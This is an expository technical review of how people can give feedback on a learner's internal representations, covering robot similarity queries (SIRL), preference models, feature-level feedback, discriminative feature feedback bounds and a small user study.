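# Human feedback on a learner's representations: what people can usefully say about its concepts, and how reliably

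## What it means to give feedback on a representation

A machine-learning system usually turns its input into an internal description, called a representation, and computes its outputs from that. The representation is often an embedding, a list of numbers that makes it possible to measure how far apart two inputs are. People who train these systems mostly give output feedback, such as judging which of two replies is better or which of two movements they would rather see. Representation feedback consists of human judgments meant to shape or assess the representation itself. Much of the work on it comes from robotics.

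*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot carrying a mug of coffee to a table for an owner whose wishes change with the circumstances. A favourite mug should travel close to the table, so that it survives a slip. When steam from a hot meal interferes with the robot's vision, the owner prefers a wide clearance. A full mug should stay away from the laptop, while a small espresso can go right beside it to save space. Height above the table and distance from the laptop matter throughout, even as the owner's wishes change.

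We can split the robot's judgment of a behaviour into two stages. A behaviour ξ is the whole sequence of states the robot passes through. The representation φ turns that sequence into a short description φ(ξ), and a function R scores the description, giving the reward R(φ(ξ)). In the simulated robot arm that Bobu, Liu and colleagues used, one behaviour is 21 states of 97 numbers each, or 2,037 numbers. Their simulated person cares about four features: height above the table, whether the cup is upright, horizontal distance from the laptop, and distance from the human. So φ has to reduce 2,037 numbers to something like those four features, and R has to weight them. When the person's wishes change, R changes and φ can stay the same.

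### What a preference has to teach

The commonest kind of output feedback shows a person two behaviours, A and B, and asks which one they prefer. To learn from the answer, the robot needs some account of how answers arise from rewards. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(\phi(A))}}{e^{R(\phi(A))} + e^{R(\phi(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that the person picks A, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is about 73%, and if higher by 3, about 95%. The formula thus allows for people sometimes picking the option with the lower reward, whether by mistake or because the two are nearly tied. Training adjusts φ and R to make the answers people gave as probable as possible.

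Suppose path A keeps the mug low and well clear of the laptop, while path B carries it high and straight over the keyboard. The owner picks A. The robot should raise R(φ(A)) relative to R(φ(B)), but it can't tell from the answer why the owner chose A. The owner may have cared about the height, the laptop, or the robot's elbow, which happened to be bent in A and straight in B. If the robot already has the right four features, it only has to learn four weights, and a few well-chosen pairs would be enough. If it must also learn φ, it has to use the same answer to work out which of 2,037 numbers matter.

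Preferences also leave the division between φ and R undetermined, however many we collect, because they constrain only the combined function R(φ(ξ)). If a reversible transformation scrambles φ and R undoes the scrambling, every predicted probability stays the same. This hardly matters for a robot with one fixed task, but it matters a good deal if we keep φ and learn a new R later.

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly the joint problem can go. The researchers trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 preference pairs generated from a known true reward. The learned rewards predicted unseen preferences correctly 93% to 98% of the time. But robots that optimised them succeeded at scratching an itch in only 1% of attempts, compared with 97% for robots that optimised the true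 reward, and at feeding a patient in 60%, compared with 99%. In the feeding task, the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The two agree when the spoon approaches the face from the front, as it did in nearly all the training paths, but optimising the signed difference sends the spoon behind the patient's head.

The inputs contained everything the learner needed to find the true reward, so missing information did not cause the failure. Removing irrelevant inputs from a third task, in which an arm reaches for a target, drastically improved performance, which suggests that the problem lay in the features. But paths that approached the mouth from behind would presumably have exposed the spoon error too, so the experiment does not show that only representation feedback could have helped.

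Preferences can sometimes teach features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) took a driving task with hand-coded features and used pairwise comparisons to train an additional feature, a small neural network, together with the feature weights. The extended model predicted people's choices better than the hand-coded features alone. However, their learner started with a sensible set of features, which is much easier than starting from raw states.

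Reward models for language systems, which score candidate replies during training, have the same two stages. An encoder turns the prompt and reply into φ, and a thin final layer computes the score from φ. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that if two replies have the same φ, they must get the same score, whatever the final layer does. In their example, two thirds of people prefer the first of three replies to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If a coarse φ merges the first and third replies, the model must predict that people are evenly split between them, when in fact two thirds prefer the third. If a finer φ distinguishes all three, there are still no scores that fit, because the first reply would have to score above the second, the second above the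 third, and the third above the first.

They prove that the avoidable part of a reward model's error is exactly the sum of two losses, one from merging replies and one from disagreements that no single score can express. Refining φ reduces the merging loss but tends to expose more of the disagreement. In tests on joke ratings and sushi rankings, the total was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size, and they show that training φ and the scoring layer together is not guaranteed to find that point. Feedback that makes φ more detailed therefore won't always improve it, at least when one score has to serve people who disagree.

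### What the person looks at

Representation feedback is meant to provide information about φ directly, rather than through R. *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, by Bobu and Peng, argues that demonstrations, in which a person performs a task for the robot to learn from, teach the robot how to do the task but only indirectly what matters in doing it. The paper proposes asking people for "representation-specific" input first and task-specific input afterwards. Representation-specific input covers quite different activities, and the most useful way to sort them is by what the person has in front of them.

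A person can judge how several items relate to one another, such as which two of three mug paths are most alike, which photographs belong in one group, or which pair differs in an interesting way. The learner then arranges its embedding to match the answers, for instance by placing similar items close together. The person doesn't have to name any features, which helps when they can't put into words what they attend to. But they never see the embedding, so their answers would be the same whether it was excellent, useless or not yet built.

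**Named features and concept values.** Here the person judges one aspect at a time. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) show two states and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from the stove. They again fit the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, but use the value of that feature instead of the reward. An ordinary preference between the same two states would also depend on the laptop, the cup and everything else. If the stove is off in both states, the person can mark them as equal even though the robot is much nearer to it in one, and the learned feature then varies less with distance when there is no heat to avoid.

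Feature feedback can also be a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a robot that moves, receives a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", and passes it to a language model that edits the robot's feature set. The model can add a missing feature, mask an irrelevant one, or generalise one that is at the wrong level, such as tracking laptops when the person meant all electronics. In a small grid world where the correction called only for generalising, the method scored 0.91 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an earlier method that could only add features scored 0.59.

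The same system shows how hard it is to separate φ from R in ordinary speech. It treats every correction as evidence about which features matter, never about how much they matter. But someone who says "Stay even further away from the laptop" wants an existing feature to weigh more, and the system ignores that part of the message.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) is a borderline case of output feedback. Its annotators name their own criteria, such as speed, smoothness or damage, and give a separate preference on each. Each preference still judges behaviour, but by naming the criteria, the annotators also supply a list of features.

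Most answers about named features describe the world or the person's wishes, but a correction to a reported concept is a judgment on something the learner itself computed. For example, a concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then computes its answer from them alone, so a person can see that the model has labeled a mug upright and overrule that label.

After training, a person can look at a display of the representations the learner has formed and judge them. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active units drawn from a large set. The person might read a collection of texts that activate one unit and judge whether they share a concept.

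People judge the learner's own representation only when they respond to these displays or correct reported concepts. Their other answers are material for building a representation. Ten thousand careful similarity answers can teach a researcher a lot about how people see mugs, but the researcher still has to find out how the embedding represents mugs after training on them. Watching the robot is a poor substitute for inspecting its representation. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that behaviour rarely reveals the underlying reason for a failure. In an earlier paper, Bobu and Peng noted that researchers had done less work on interfaces through which a robot could show people what it had learned.

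Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classify feedback differently. Their review of 141 papers, *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, identifies nine dimensions. One of them, content level, separates feedback on particular instances of behaviour from feedback on features and feedback at a more general, "meta" level. This distinction is useful for designing an interface, but it does less to separate preferences from similarity questions. Both can involve showing a person whole behaviours, but a preference gives information about R and φ together, while a similarity question targets φ.

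### A definition of alignment

To decide whether any of this has worked, one needs a standard for a good representation. Bobu, Peng and colleagues propose one. They suppose that the person also has a representation, φ_H, which picks out what matters to them from what they observe, o_H. The robot has φ_R and its own observations, o_R, of the same sequence of states **s**. The alignment between the two is

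$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{\mathbf{s}} \left\lVert F^{\top}\phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \right\rVert^2 - \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

F is a linear map, so it can only rescale the robot's numbers and add them together. The first term measures how far the best such map falls short of reproducing the person's features. The second is a penalty of λ for each of the dim(Φ_R) numbers in the robot's representation. Higher values of ψ are better.

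Suppose the owner attends to height h and laptop distance d. If a robot stores h + d and h − d, F can recover both features exactly, since half the sum of the two numbers is h and half their difference is d. The representation only looks misaligned, and its penalty is 2λ. If a robot stores only h, F cannot recover d, because h carries no information about it. A third robot stores the raw coordinates of every joint and object. These determine the laptop distance, but calculating it takes squares and a square root, which a linear map cannot compute, and the robot is also penalized for every coordinate it stores.

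The formula is based on four requirements. The representation should contain everything the person cares about for the task. It should leave out what is irrelevant, because irrelevant features make false correlations more likely. A robot should be able to recover the person's features from it easily, without demanding much human time, which is why F is restricted to linear maps. Finally, people should be able to understand it, a requirement that does not appear in the equation. The argument is that meeting this requirement takes little extra work once F is known, because the robot can then show people examples labelled with its translated features, though someone still has to make the translation intelligible.

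The definition works better as a statement of the aim than as a measure, because computing ψ requires φ_H, which nobody knows for a real person. When Bobu, Peng and colleagues replotted earlier robot results with this metric, they used feature sets that the experimenters had specified as the truth, and they say they offer no practical way of solving the full problem. Counting dimensions is also a crude guard against false correlations. In the feeding task, the signed spoon difference and the true distance are each a single number, so the penalty is the same for both. The recovery term can distinguish them, provided the sum includes states behind the patient's head. An estimate made only from the training paths would miss the fault, as the preference test did.

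Similarity answers and feature answers can serve as indirect evidence about φ_H, and displays of the internals as evidence about φ_R. Neither kind of evidence determines R. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) reflect this in how they classify feedback in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Each of their primary types, which include comparisons, critique and corrections of behaviour, can teach a reward on its own. Supplementary types, such as emergency stops, only assist a primary one. A separate representation-focused group contains similarity questions and feature traces. In a feature trace, a person guides the robot through states along which one feature steadily decreases. They call feature traces "purely supplementary" and propose collecting representation feedback first and a primary type afterwards.

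In the mug example, an owner who says that two paths are alike because both stay low has not said whether low is good. A robot with a perfect φ and no R cannot rank any two paths, so in reward learning people must still give preferences as well as answer questions about the representation. Those extra questions are worth asking only if they reduce the number of preferences needed or help the resulting reward generalize to new situations. The survey's representation-focused group does not include inspecting a trained learner's internals. The survey covers feedback from which a system learns a reward, whereas a person who inspects a trained model may only want to know whether to trust it.

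## When a question about the representation tells the learner more than a question about an output

A person answering a question about a representation could have spent that time judging another output. Counting the possible answers gives a first comparison between the two kinds of question. If a question has n possible answers, an answer conveys at most log₂ n bits on average, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

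| Question | Possible answers | Most that one answer can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two behaviours do you prefer? | 2 | 1 bit |
| Which two of these three are most alike? | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Which of F features made the difference? | F | log₂ F bits (2.81 if F = 7) |
| How good is this behaviour, from 1 to 10? | 10 | log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits |

The ten-point rating in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) is output feedback, and it has more capacity than a choice among seven features. The paper also lets people mark two behaviours as equal, which raises the capacity of a preference to 1.58 bits, the same as the similarity question. So capacity alone is not a general reason to ask about representations rather than outputs.

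Real answers usually convey much less than the maximum. Suppose a robot thinks one of two paths is better by one unit of reward, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the better path 73% of the time, and the answer conveys 0.16 bits. If the gap is three units, the answer conveys 0.72 bits. An answer the robot could already predict conveys almost no information.

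The value of feedback also depends on what the information is about. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that must find a hidden solution of L steps, choosing each step from a set S. If the learner finds out only whether a whole attempt is right, the difficulty grows like the number of candidate solutions, |S|^L, which is 100,000 for five steps with ten options each. If it finds out which step went wrong first, the difficulty grows like |S| × L, or 50 in the same example. A correction of the first mistake reduces the difficulty to the order of L, and a full demonstration makes it constant.

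The position of the first error has only six possible values here, counting "no error", so it conveys at most 2.58 bits, compared with at most 1 bit for "right" or "wrong". This can't account for a 2,000-fold difference. Nearly every attempt fails, so "wrong" is the likely answer, and it rules out only one candidate in 100,000. The position of the first error also confirms every step before it.

However, all four kinds of feedback in this example are about outputs. If a learner learns too slowly from preferences, someone could ask it a better question about outputs before asking about the representation. The ranking of question types can also depend on the environment. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives a simple choice problem in which a few parameters determine whether demonstrations or comparisons are more informative.

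### A person who doesn't care about the laptop

Some features cannot show up in a person's preferences at all. Suppose the robot is carrying the owner's favourite mug, which is empty. The owner still wants it low but has no wish about the laptop, because there is nothing to spill. If h is the height of a path and w is how much the owner cares about height, the reward is −wh, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

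$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w(h_B - h_A)}}$$

The probabilities of the owner's answers do not depend on d, the distance from the laptop. They would be the same if there were no laptop in the room, so even a million answers would not teach the robot how to compute d from its 2,037 raw numbers. If the robot already computes d, it can learn from preferences that d has zero weight today, but that is a fact about the reward function R, not the representation φ.

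Path A is 20 cm high and passes 10 cm from the laptop. Path B is the same height but passes 90 cm away. Path C is 30 cm high and passes 10 cm away. The owner would have no preference between A and B. But if asked which two of the three are most alike, the owner would probably pair A with C, which differ by 10 cm in height, rather than A with B, which differ by 80 cm in clearance. A robot that represents only height would treat A and B as identical and pair those. The owner's similarity answer is therefore evidence against the robot's representation. Enough such answers could teach the robot to separate paths by clearance, so that it would have the feature it needs when the owner later fills the mug.

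This works only if people judge similarity by more than what they want at the moment. Bobu and colleagues argue that they do, because similarity answers reflect the whole range of tasks a person has in mind, while the reward for one task may ignore features that matter in others. But some participants in their study struggled to trade off the two features, and the researchers concede that the answers might not be fully independent of preferences. An owner who is thinking about the empty mug might pair A with B because both are low, and the answer would then give the learner no information about clearance. It seems sensible to ask similarity questions before giving people a task, as Bobu and colleagues did.

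Preferences from other people, or from the same owner on another day, could also reveal the laptop feature. Still, in the simulations by Bobu and colleagues, 1,000 similarity answers produced better representations than 1,000 preferences spread over 10 or 50 simulated people. A preference is more informative than a similarity answer when two paths look alike to a person who would strongly prefer one of them. This may happen when the paths differ by a slight tilt of a full mug and only one of them causes a spill.

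### Asking for the reason behind a preference

A learner can ask a person directly which feature they had in mind instead of inferring it from a similarity answer. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a car to drive, asked which they preferred, and then asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for their choice. Ten participants answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that included the feature question. In new driving situations, they chose the behaviour learned from the richer answers 74% of the time.

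The comparison was not quite even, because a richer query asks for two answers and can convey up to 3.81 bits. In a pilot study, Basu and colleagues also estimated that a person facing a reward gap of one unit would choose the higher-reward option about 83% of the time with plain comparisons and over 99% of the time with the richer ones. They suggest that this is partly because their algorithm picked pairs that differed in only a few features when it planned to ask for a reason, so some of the benefit may have come from easier comparisons. The seven features were also fixed in advance and easy to interpret, so the answers taught the car how to weight features but not how to construct them.

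Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also draw conclusions from what people leave out. In their task, people choose between two mushrooms described by six features, such as colour, weight and smell. If someone prefers a mushroom and mentions only its colour, the learner treats the other five features as irrelevant to that choice. It can then swap the values of those features between the two mushrooms and keep the same answer. If the mushrooms differ in all five, one human answer yields 31 extra training pairs. In simulations, the benefit was largest when only one of the six features affected the reward.

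Peng and colleagues divided 36 participants equally among three kinds of question. People who gave a separate preference on each feature took longer than people who only compared mushrooms, and found the task harder. People who compared mushrooms and described the important features in words did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group on either measure, but groups of 12 may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. The researchers told participants which reward function to use, so the experiment does not show how well people can report their own reasons.

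### Discriminative feature feedback

When the learner's task is to label things, a person can give a reason each time it makes a mistake. Dasgupta and colleagues introduced a formal version of this in 2018, called discriminative feature feedback. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, illustrate it with a learner that mistakes a horse for a zebra:

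1. A picture of a horse arrives.
2. The learner predicts "zebra" and, as its explanation, shows an earlier picture that had the label "zebra".
3. If the prediction were right, the teacher would add nothing.
4. Since it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label, "horse", and names a feature that is true of the new picture and false of the one offered as an explanation. Here the feature is "has no stripes".

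The example in step 2 gives the teacher something specific to contrast with the new picture. A teacher who had to explain horses in general would have to say much more, and much of it would be true of zebras too.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives a simple way to use the answers. The learner keeps a list of rules, each attached to a stored example. A new rule has no conditions, so it matches everything that reaches it. When the zebra rule wrongly matches a horse and the teacher answers "no stripes", the learner adds the opposite as a condition, so the rule now requires stripes. Suppose the world divides into m groups, each with a single label, and one feature separates any two groups with different labels. Then a correct rule needs at most m − 1 conditions, one for each other group, and there are at most m such rules. The learner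 therefore makes at most m(m − 1) mistakes, which is 90 for ten groups.

This bound does not depend on the number of available features, which could even be infinite. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) prove in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no learner can improve on the order of m² in this setting.

Bar Oz and colleagues compare this kind of feedback with labels alone. The standard measure for labels alone is the Littlestone dimension, which is the maximum number of mistakes the best deterministic learner can be forced to make when it receives only the correct label after each prediction. Their feature-feedback dimension is the corresponding maximum for a learner that also receives a distinguishing feature after each mistake. Both measures assume that the teacher's answers are all consistent with some teacher in a known class.

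They construct a problem in which the feature-feedback dimension is 1 and the Littlestone dimension is infinite. Each item is an endless string of zeros and ones, and its label is the digit at one secret position. If the learner receives only labels, an adversary can always present a string that has 0 at half of the positions that could still be the secret one and 1 at the other half, then declare the learner's prediction wrong. Infinitely many positions remain possible, so the adversary can do this forever. With feature feedback, the learner keeps predicting 0 and offers the all-zeros string as its explanation. When the learner makes its first mistake, the teacher must name a feature that distinguishes the new string from the all-zeros string. In this problem that feature is always the digit at the secret position, so the learner then knows the whole rule.

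Limiting the strings to 1,024 positions helps explain the result. The best learner with labels alone then makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake can halve the candidates, while the learner with features still makes one. Naming one of 1,024 positions conveys ten bits, and each label conveys one. The gap becomes infinite when there are infinitely many positions and the teacher always reveals the rule, as this one does. A teacher who named some other position where the two strings differ would also be truthful but would help much less.

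Bar Oz and colleagues also analyse a problem closer to everyday classification. There are R groups, each defined by at most M features that must all be present, and everything outside the groups gets a default label. The feature-feedback dimension is at most RM, and they show that it equals RM in a natural worst case. With five groups defined by three features each, the learner would make at most 15 mistakes, however many irrelevant features there are.

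### What a mistaken teacher costs

These guarantees assume that the teacher is always right. Bar Oz and colleagues consider a teacher who gives a wrong label or feature in up to k rounds, on a problem with feature-feedback dimension d. They show that a learner can limit its mistakes to (k + 1)d + k by restarting whenever it has made more mistakes than a perfect teacher would allow. They also construct a problem in which no learner can guarantee fewer than (k + 1)d − k − 2. For d = 10 and k = 20, these bounds are 230 and 188. With a perfect teacher the limit would be ten, so each bad answer raises it by about nine or more. With labels alone and a Littlestone dimension of ten, each wrong label raises the limit by about one in the long run, plus a term that grows more slowly.

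The constructed problem uses secret sharing, a method from cryptography that splits a secret into pieces so that any d pieces reveal it and d − 1 pieces reveal nothing. Each feature the teacher names is one piece, and pieces combine only if the learner obtained them by offering the same example as its explanation. If that example had a wrong label, all its pieces are useless, but the learner can't discover this until it has made d mistakes.

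No human teacher would give reasons in this way, and the lower bound does not apply to every problem. For the model with m groups and k bad answers, Sabato's algorithm makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. With ten groups and five bad answers, the limit is 140, compared with 915 under the earlier bound of Dasgupta and Sabato if all five errors can be alike. Each bad answer adds ten mistakes to the limit, although the dimension of the problem is on the order of 100. A learner can also ignore the features and rely on labels, so feature answers need not leave it worse off. But labels alone give no limit on mistakes in the secret-position problem, where the features had helped most, so the fallback is useless there.

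### How many similarity answers it takes

Similarity answers raise a different difficulty, because a learner may need a great many of them. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, describes each item by a list x of p numbers that give the strength of p features. The squared distance between two items is

$$d(x, y) = (x - y)^{\top} \Phi \, (x - y)$$

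where Φ is a symmetric p × p table called the feature matrix. Its diagonal entries give the importance of each feature, and the others describe how features overlap. The learner tries to recover Φ from comparisons of whether x is closer to y or to z. Multiplying all of Φ by a positive number changes no answer, so its overall scale stays unknown.

A symmetric table over p features has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries. When the items are sampled at random, the learner needs p(p + 1)/2 − 1 comparisons, or 54 for ten features. The −1 is there because the scale doesn't matter. The learner needs fewer comparisons if an agent may construct the items and the distances depend on only r combinations of the features. Kumar's summary gives the number as r(r + 1)/2 + p − r + 1, which is 17 for p = 10 and r = 4. The formal theorem has −1 in place of +1, which gives 15 and matches the proof outline.

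For a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units, the sampled count is about 134 million comparisons. A person who answered one every ten seconds, day and night, would need more than 42 years. Approximate recovery takes fewer comparisons. Kumar tested the method on a dictionary of 4,096 features from ChessGPT, a model trained on chess games. A computer with access to the true matrix supplied the feedback. When the items had only a few active features, ten million comparisons produced a matrix with a correlation of 0.97 to the true one, and one million produced one with a correlation of 0.72.

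Even perfect recovery of Φ does not identify the individual features. The robot described earlier stored the sum and difference of height and laptop distance. If both numbers are divided by √2, its embedding is a rotation of one that stores the two features separately, so all distances are the same in both and no similarity answer can distinguish them. The two embeddings are equally aligned under the definition Bobu, Peng and colleagues proposed, but someone who wants to know which number stands for height must ask a different kind of question. If the true features are at right angles and differ in importance, only their signs remain ambiguous, but a person's features may not meet those conditions.

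People could not supply the constructed comparisons, although Kumar suggests that the agent could be a person or a language model. The agent uses the true Φ to build pairs of items whose distances are exactly equal, often by stretching one of them by a calculated amount. A person would have to recognise an exact tie between combinations such as 0.37 of "tree" minus 1.2 of "car", which no picture could show. The sampled version also relies on stretching items into exact ties. Since every one of these comparisons is a tie, the learner gets all its information from the choice of items, which only an agent that already knows Φ can make. Kumar's counts therefore measure how few comparisons such an agent needs to teach the matrix, and they don't show how many questions a learner would have to ask a person.

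Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, use comparisons that people could make. They need a measure of similarity because they want algorithms to treat similar individuals similarly. An expert might say whether one chest X-ray is more like a second or a third in its evidence of pneumonia. The answers may contain errors, especially in close calls, and the method still recovers a low-rank Φ approximately, with an error that shrinks as the number of individuals grows. But the proof assumes answers to a fixed share of all possible triplets. With 100 X-rays there are 970,200 triplets, so even a tenth of them would require about 97,000 expert judgments.

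### The case for asking only about outputs

These drawbacks may be a reason to stay with output feedback. People use a system for its outputs, so feedback on outputs directly tests what they care about. Katz and colleagues defend learning features from preferences on these grounds. They write that by learning a feature from a user's own choices, "we ensure that our features are representative enough to adequately model user reward." A representation that perfectly matches human similarity judgments is no use if the robot still fails at its task, such as carrying coffee without spilling it.

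This argument is strong when people can judge outputs in the situations where the system will be used. Feedback on the representation is more attractive when nobody knows which situations to include, as with the feeding robot's misplaced spoon. Katz and colleagues also chose all their questions using the hand-coded features they started from, and they warn that avoiding overfitting might take too much data if the approach were extended to a fully nonlinear reward.

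Supporters of output feedback can also point out that a preference is one of its least informative forms. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that comparisons omit how strongly someone prefers an option, that numerical scores express more, and that language can convey a lot in one evaluation. It also describes a tradeoff between the richness of feedback and its efficiency. A fair test of representation feedback should therefore compare it with the best output question people can answer in the same time, not just with a plain preference.

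A system with one fixed task has even less need of extra features. If the owner will never care about the laptop, learning to measure its distance is wasted effort. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for choosing among options with several objectives. It compares a learner that sees an option's scores on every objective at once with a learner that sees one score at a time. Suppose there are four objectives and one option is better by the same margin on all of them. If the learner must establish that the option is better on every objective, seeing all four scores together cuts the number of samples to a quarter. If the first objective settles the matter, seeing the other scores saves no samples. The scores in this theory are noisy measurements, not human answers, but the result supports the claim that information about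 irrelevant features has no value for a fixed task.

Feedback about features can help even when the task is fixed, because the learner may not know which features are relevant, and people can often tell it which ones are. The secret-position problem is a single fixed task, and one feature answer solves it. In the mushroom experiments, the reward function was also fixed during learning, and feature answers helped most when five of the six features were irrelevant.

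Pretrained models also weaken the case for representation feedback, because a large model may already represent laptop distance and not need to be taught it. One can test this by fitting a simple function to the model's internal activity and checking whether it predicts the feature on new examples. If the model has discarded the feature, no reward function fitted on top can restore it. Pretraining does not always help, though. When Bobu and colleagues pretrained their network to reconstruct its inputs, similarity learning improved in a simple grid world but got worse with a robot arm. Their networks were small, so this result is weak evidence about large models trained on varied data.

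Even if the model has the right feature, the learner has to find it. Suppose exactly one of 16,384 candidate features determines what a person wants. Identifying it takes 14 bits, and therefore at least 14 preferences, or more if people make errors. A person might identify the feature in one sentence, if the learner can connect the words to it. In a flight-booking experiment, Peng and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to turn descriptions such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops" into a list of relevant features. GPT-4 could already interpret the word "stop", but the information that stops mattered had to come from the traveller. With the list, the reward model learned from fewer examples than it needed with comparisons alone.

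## Teaching an embedding with similarity questions

Similarity-based implicit representation learning, or SIRL, is a procedure for training a robot's embedding on similarity questions. Bobu and colleagues designed it so that many people can contribute to one representation φ, while each user still gets their own reward function R:

1. A person watches three behaviours and picks the two that are most alike.
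2. The robot records those two as the chosen pair and the third as the odd one out.
3. From many such answers, the robot trains φ to place each chosen pair close together and the odd one further away.
4. The robot freezes φ, so that later training cannot change it.
5. Each user says which of two behaviours they prefer, many times over, and the robot fits R to the answers with the Bradley-Terry model.

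If the robot showed only two behaviours and asked whether they were similar, each person would have to choose their own threshold for similarity. Bobu and colleagues also cite evidence that people are better at making relative judgments than at rating similarity with a number.

### From an answer to an embedding

Step 3 needs a number that is high when the embedding contradicts an answer and zero when it clearly agrees. SIRL uses the triplet loss:

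$$\mathcal{L}(A, P, N) = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

Here d is the squared distance between two embeddings. A is the reference point, or anchor, P is the behaviour that should be near it, and N is the one that should be far from it. The margin α is how much larger d(A, N) must be than d(A, P) for the loss to be zero.

A question about three behaviours has no anchor, because the person only says which two belong together. SIRL therefore uses each member of the chosen pair as the anchor once and adds the results:

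$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \mathcal{L}(P_1, P_2, N) + \mathcal{L}(P_2, P_1, N)$$

Suppose φ currently places the chosen pair at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the odd one out at (0, 1.2), and the margin is 1. The squared distance within the pair is 1. The odd one is at a squared distance of 1.2² = 1.44 from the first member and 1² + 1.2² = 2.44 from the second. The two parts of the loss are

$$\max(1 - 1.44 + 1,\, 0) = 0.56 \qquad \max(1 - 2.44 + 1,\, 0) = 0$$

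and the total is 0.56. The chosen pair is already the closest of the three possible pairs, so the embedding agrees with the person. The loss is still above zero because the odd one is only slightly further from (0, 0) than the other member of the pair is. Training can remove the loss by pushing the odd one up to about (0, 1.42), or by drawing the pair together. If (1, 0) had been the only anchor, the loss would have been zero and training would have left all three points where they were.

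The margin also rules out a trivial solution. If φ mapped every behaviour to the same point, all distances would be zero, so without a margin the loss would be zero. With a margin of 1, the loss would be 2 on every answer.

The embedding learns to represent height and laptops from how paths vary within and between the pairs people choose, since the loss itself refers to neither. Suppose people keep pairing two low paths when the robot's elbow is bent in one and straight in the other. To map those paths close together, φ must not depend on the elbow's position. φ also has to encode height if people keep separating paths that differ in little else.

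### Simulated answers

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL on simulated people, whose features they knew exactly. One test used the robot arm with 2,037 input numbers. The other used a small grid world, where a path has 19 numbers. The features there are the distances to a laptop and two obstacles, and the angle at which the robot ends up holding a cup. In both tests, φ had to compress a path into six numbers. The simulated person calculated the four true features of each path and paired the two paths whose features were closest.

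For comparison, the researchers trained other embeddings on preferences, which came either from one ideal person who weighted all the features equally or from 10 or 50 people with different rewards. Each method that used human feedback received the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. Two more embeddings used no human answers. One came from a network that had learned to reconstruct its inputs, and the other came from a network with random weights.

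The first metric was feature prediction error. The researchers froze each embedding, fitted a linear map from its six numbers to the four true features, and calculated the mean squared error on held-out behaviours. This resembles the first term in Bobu, Peng and colleagues' definition of alignment. The second metric, test preference accuracy, measures how well φ helps with new rewards. For each of 20 new reward functions, they trained a network on 10 to 190 preferences and counted how many unseen preferences it predicted correctly.

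With 1,000 answers, SIRL had the lowest feature error and the highest preference accuracy in both worlds. In the grid world, 100 answers worked about as well as 1,000. With the robot arm, SIRL did no better than a random embedding at 100 answers, and began to do better only at 500 and 1,000. Freezing φ is risky when answers are scarce, because the robot can't repair a poor embedding while it learns rewards. Still, SIRL did better with φ frozen, while every other method did better when the robot could keep adjusting its embedding.

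The robot often learned rewards better from a random embedding than from one pretrained on preferences. The random embedding was not frozen, so the robot was learning each reward from scratch. Bobu and colleagues suggest that preference training picks up features that only correlate with the preferred paths, and that a wrongly biased embedding is a worse starting point than an untrained one. Dividing the preferences among many people also hurts. With 50 people, even 1,000 preferences come to only 20 each, and in the grid world the resulting φ had a higher feature error than random weights.

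These simulations favored similarity questions because the simulated person never made a mistake and compared paths on exactly the four features that both metrics test. Real people may compare paths on other features, or on different features from one question to the next.

### Ten people and 1,000 answers

The user study used the simulated robot arm with only two features, height above the table and horizontal distance from the laptop. The ten participants were 20 to 28 years old and came from the campus community. Most had a technical background. They could rotate the scene, replay each path and practise before the recorded questions began. Each then answered 100 similarity questions.

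The researchers gave each participant a scenario only after that. In one, smoke filled the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. In another, the mug was also empty, so the robot should stay close to the laptop as well. Each participant then compared 100 pairs of paths with their scenario in mind. The researchers pooled all 1,000 similarity answers to train a single φ, fitted a separate reward to 70 of each person's preferences, and tested it on the other 30.

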